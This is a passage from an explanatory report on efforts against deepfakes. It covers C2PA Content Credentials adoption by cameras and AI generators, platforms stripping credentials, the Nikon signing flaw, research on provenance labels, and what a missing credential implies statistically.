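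Technology companies have begun to combine some of these checks. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, reports that Google's Gemini can look for both Google's SynthID watermark and Content Credentials, and that OpenAI released a similar tool in 2026. Both tools rely on marks that cooperating companies add, so detecting a fake from an open-source model that doesn't mark its output still requires statistical or physical methods.

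### Sexual deepfakes

Gregory's doubts about using provenance against sexual deepfakes also apply to detection. Dorota Mani described a case that shows why at the Senate hearing where Ibrahim testified. Boys at school had used AI to make sexually explicit images of her 14-year-old daughter and other girls. The school knew where the images came from but took little disciplinary action, and Mani said it repeatedly gave the excuse that no state or federal law applied.

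Gregory asked Congress for a federal law against such images, and told the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that search engines should make them harder to find. Farid wants to target the companies that make the abuse easy and profitable, including web hosts, app stores and payment firms. He helped Microsoft build PhotoDNA, which uses fingerprints to find known images of child sexual abuse. The tool works fairly well because the same images keep circulating, but he told Scientific American that someone using AI can make 100 new ones in 30 seconds. He also criticises the Take It Down Act, a US law against sexual images shared without consent, for giving platforms 48 hours to remove an image and leaving victims to find the copies themselves.

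## How far Content Credentials have spread and how well they hold up

Ibrahim says provenance can work across the whole internet. Signing is cheap and fast enough for that, but manufacturers have to build it into each camera, and every website between the photographer and the viewer has to leave the record intact.

### Which cameras and generators sign

By December 2026 the big commercial AI image generators were mostly signing their output automatically, while most cameras that could sign did so only for photographers who chose it. IPTC (2026), the news-industry standards body, which promotes Content Credentials, published a list of working products in July. Together with the companies' own pages, it gives this picture:

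| Maker | What gets a signed record | Automatic or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Every JPEG from the phone's camera app | Automatic |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 | Images edited with AI | Automatic for those edits |
| Apple iPhone 18 Pro | Photos taken in Reference mode, under Apple's own system | Optional |
| Sony | Still photos from certain cameras | Optional |
| Canon | Photos from two professional models, for news organisations | Optional |
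| Leica and Nikon | Photos from some high-end cameras, under older versions of the standard | Optional |
| OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft | Output of their AI generators | Automatic |

Camera makers have been slow to support Content Credentials. Leica and Nikon began adding support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Video is further behind. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, its service for photographers, still excluded video in December 2026, although IPTC lists one Sony camcorder that signs video. France Télévisions signs recordings of its daily news, but IPTC knew of no broadcaster using the standard for live streams.

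The Pixel 10 comes closest to what Ibrahim wants from ordinary phones, and it goes further than he asked, since he would have signing disabled by default and let users turn it on. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain that the phone uses each signing key for only one image, so nobody can link two photos by comparing their certificates. The phone also has a protected clock that can time-stamp pictures offline. Hanna moved to Google from Truepic.

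Apple built its own system, Reference Image. Apple's servers turn signed sensor data into a picture that the user can compare with the ordinary photo to see any edits. Apple limits the feature to iPhone 18 Pro models (Apple, 2026). At launch it wasn't available in China, and users in the EU could view reference images but not take them. Apple lets other developers' apps display the pictures, but only on its own operating systems. That is a setback for Ibrahim's hope of one open standard that every platform can read.

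Truepic tried to get its photo-signing software onto phones through their chips. In 2023 Qualcomm announced that its Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 processor could use the software to sign photos in a protected part of the chip. But a phone maker still has to turn such a feature on in its camera app. Samsung's Galaxy S25 runs on a later Snapdragon and adds credentials to AI edits, not to every photo. The Pixel 10 does sign every photo, but it uses Google's own chip and certificate authority. The standard can therefore spread without bringing Truepic much business.

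Truepic had more success with AI companies. It acted as the certificate authority for the credentials that OpenAI began adding to images in 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company's products had passed the C2PA's conformance program and that its images would also carry Google's SynthID watermark. OpenAI added the watermark to audio in July. It also runs a public checking tool, which gives no verdict on an image if it finds neither credentials nor a watermark.

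The C2PA has also sought approval of its specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), under the number ISO 22144. According to an undated Truepic post, an ISO committee was reviewing the specification. Approval would make the standard easier for governments to cite, but an ISO edition would fix one version of a specification that keeps changing and had already reached version 2.4 by July 2026.

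### What platforms do with the record

In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials. Reporters then posted it to eight social platforms using the default settings. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that no platform kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", and viewers had to open the description to see the disclosure.

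The test was small, with one clip from one generator, but the result was the same all eight times. Some of the platforms belong to Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all sit on the C2PA's steering committee.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). In 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

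Indicator counted labels, which a platform can also base on a watermark or its own detector, so these rates don't show how many credentials survived. Some failures began before the upload. Meta's generator did not seem to add credentials, although Meta helps run the C2PA. The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept a video's credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

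Both tests also concern AI content. Ibrahim's argument about protesters and war crimes depends on platforms showing that a real video came from a camera, and few do. YouTube has a label for this, and Truepic says it uploaded the first video to receive it. LinkedIn displays a "cr" icon on images with valid credentials, but IPTC points out that LinkedIn removes the credentials from the copy it shows. Viewers therefore can't check the signature themselves.

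Elsewhere, people usually need a browser extension to see credentials. PetaPixel tried one for two weeks in 2025 and found it mostly useless because the rollout of credentials had been disjointed. Software that supports credentials can still miss valid ones. According to Google's help page, Google Photos reads versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the standard and ignores credentials stored separately from the file. Ignoring those credentials makes the C2PA's online backups less useful.

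News publishers sometimes deliberately remove a picture's earlier credentials to protect sources. The standard allows them to remove only sensitive details, such as a source's location, and keep the rest of the history, but many tools don't yet support this. IPTC therefore advises publishers to delete all earlier credentials and add a new signature to the finished picture. Readers can still confirm who published the picture, but they can no longer check the camera's signature.

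### Incentives and laws

These results fit what Ibrahim told senators in 2024, that consumer platforms had no financial reason to adopt provenance. Cost alone doesn't explain the delay. IPTC says a publisher's identity certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year, and that most of the expense of adoption is in adapting existing systems. Brendan Quinn, its managing director, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to implement the standard immediately but lacked the will.

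Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in the C2PA, acknowledged to Indicator that platforms displayed the credentials inconsistently. He said many platforms read them but sometimes used them only internally, and he expected more platforms to show the data within months. The 2026 audit partly supports what he said.

Lawmakers have begun to give companies the incentive they lacked. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can read, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These rules began to apply in 2026, according to *AI Labels Everywhere*, a guide for marketers (Satish M, 2026). The Act doesn't prescribe the C2PA standard, but according to IPTC the EU's code of practice recommends combining signed metadata with a watermark. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October 2026 to comply.

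California's rules cover more of what Ibrahim argues for. Large platforms must make information about whether content is AI-generated "conspicuously available" and must not knowingly strip provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. These requirements take effect in January 2027, so the audits so far cannot show whether they work. From 2028, camera and phone makers must give users the option to sign what they capture. Until then, the new laws mostly produce labels for AI content and do little to help verify genuine footage.

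Some platforms are relying on other methods. Hutchinson (2026) reports that Instagram is putting more of the responsibility for labelling on the people who post (*Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*), that Facebook will limit the reach of unlabelled AI content (*Facebook expands AI disclosures*), and that X is testing automatic detection (*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). A rule that depends on honest users won't catch a deliberate forger, and Facebook will need either surviving credentials or a detector to find AI content that nobody has declared.

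### When a valid signature gives false assurance

In September 2025, soon after Nikon added signing to its Z6III camera, a photographer showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. The flaw was in a mode that combines several exposures. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

The camera had put a genuine signature on a false statement without anyone breaking the cryptography, so a checking tool could not detect the problem. Revocation stops people from relying on such signatures, but it also casts doubt on honest photographers' pictures, because the tool can't distinguish them from forgeries signed by the same kind of camera. It also works only if the tool checks for revoked certificates.

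In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a 2026 Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance, because its owner controls the device and may tamper with it. They consider protected hardware essential, and the Pixel 10 and Apple's Reference Image both use it. Gregory explains that Apple can also revoke a single sensor if its pictures stop looking like the output of that hardware. This would be much less disruptive than what Nikon had to do.

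Protected hardware still can't guarantee that the scene in front of the lens is real. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection to Apple's system, because someone could photograph a fake on a screen. Sony says its cameras can use depth information to confirm that the subject was three-dimensional. Apple runs a private fraud check on the sensor data, but its technical paper doesn't specify whether the check looks for photographed screens. These checks are forms of detection, so even a signed photo may depend on the method Ibrahim hoped to move away from.

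Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. For example, someone might make a trivial AI edit to a real photograph so that it gets an accurate but misleading AI label. The study recommends that checking tools show which parts of a picture were edited, and that public tools display only high-confidence results.

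The criticism comes from inside the coalition, since Andrew Jenks, who chairs the C2PA, co-wrote the study. The C2PA's main response to such weaknesses is its conformance program, under which the Pixel camera app reached security level 2, the highest it offered in 2025. IPTC says newer versions of the standard have fixed problems in early ones, partly by requiring secure time-stamps. These changes should make failures like Nikon's rarer. Checking tools still need to show the security level in a way people understand, and Young and colleagues say the C2PA hasn't yet worked out how.

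### How people respond to the labels

Ibrahim cites a study by Feng and colleagues (2023), *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, which tested 595 people in the US and Britain on social media posts with and without provenance details. The details often made people doubt deceptive media, especially when they revealed that someone had combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some participants stopped believing honest media too. A website can invalidate a record just by resizing a picture, so showing the public every failed check could discredit honest media.

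*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* reports a larger experiment with more encouraging results. In late 2024, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed news previews to 6,114 people in Norway, Britain and the US. Some previews had no label, and others had a logo, a short note on the source or a full account of the picture's history. Labels made the images seem more transparent and credible, and increased trust in the news outlet.

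However, the experiment used no AI-generated images, so it couldn't show whether labels help people tell real from fake. The researchers filled in missing details and used placeholder text for the editing history. Participants couldn't check any of this information, so labels from a dishonest publisher might have raised trust just as much.

Labelling only AI content can also lead people to assume that anything without a label is real. Lynch and Hanna cite research on this "implied truth effect". If Instagram labels one AI image in seven, the other six may look more believable than they would if none were labelled. To counter this, Google signs ordinary photos as well, so that people learn to distinguish media with a verifiable history from media without one.

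### What a missing credential means

The chance that an unsigned image is fake depends on how many genuine photos are signed. Suppose 10% of images are fake and no fake carries a camera credential. Of every 1,000 images, 100 are fake and unsigned, and 900 are real. The chance that an unsigned image is fake is then 100 divided by the total number of unsigned images.

| Real images that are signed | Unsigned real images | Unsigned fakes | Chance that an unsigned image is fake |
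|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 855 | 100 | 10.5% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18.2% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69.0% |

If 10% of photos are fake and 5% of real ones carry credentials, a missing credential raises the chance that a photo is fake only to 10.5%, too little to be useful. Even if half of all real photos were signed, a missing credential would not be enough to make a photo suspicious. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, therefore argues that the C2PA standard works only if everything is signed. The actual share of photos signed is unknown but probably low, because the Pixel 10 is unusual among phones in signing every photo and few people own specialist cameras that support signing.

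The number of signatures that reach the viewer also matters. If 95% of real photos were signed but platforms removed nine in ten credentials, the chance that an unsigned image was fake would fall from 69% to about 11%. Cameras that signed more photos would make almost no difference until platforms stopped removing the credentials.

High adoption would make a missing credential informative, but 45 of the 145 unsigned images in the last row are still real. These would come disproportionately from people who had old phones or chose not to sign, perhaps for fear of being identified. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to suggest that content may not be trustworthy. Young and colleagues treat discrediting genuine unsigned media as a harm to prevent. The World Privacy Forum notes that Content Credentials are designed for automated systems to read and exchange. Software could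 therefore make that harm worse, because a platform could demote unsigned posts before anyone had looked at them.

A missing credential is more useful when the supposed source is known to sign its content. If a clip is presented as a France Télévisions news broadcast but has no signature, a reporter has good reason to compare it with the broadcaster's own copy. A reporter can infer almost nothing from a missing signature on a video from a bystander's phone.
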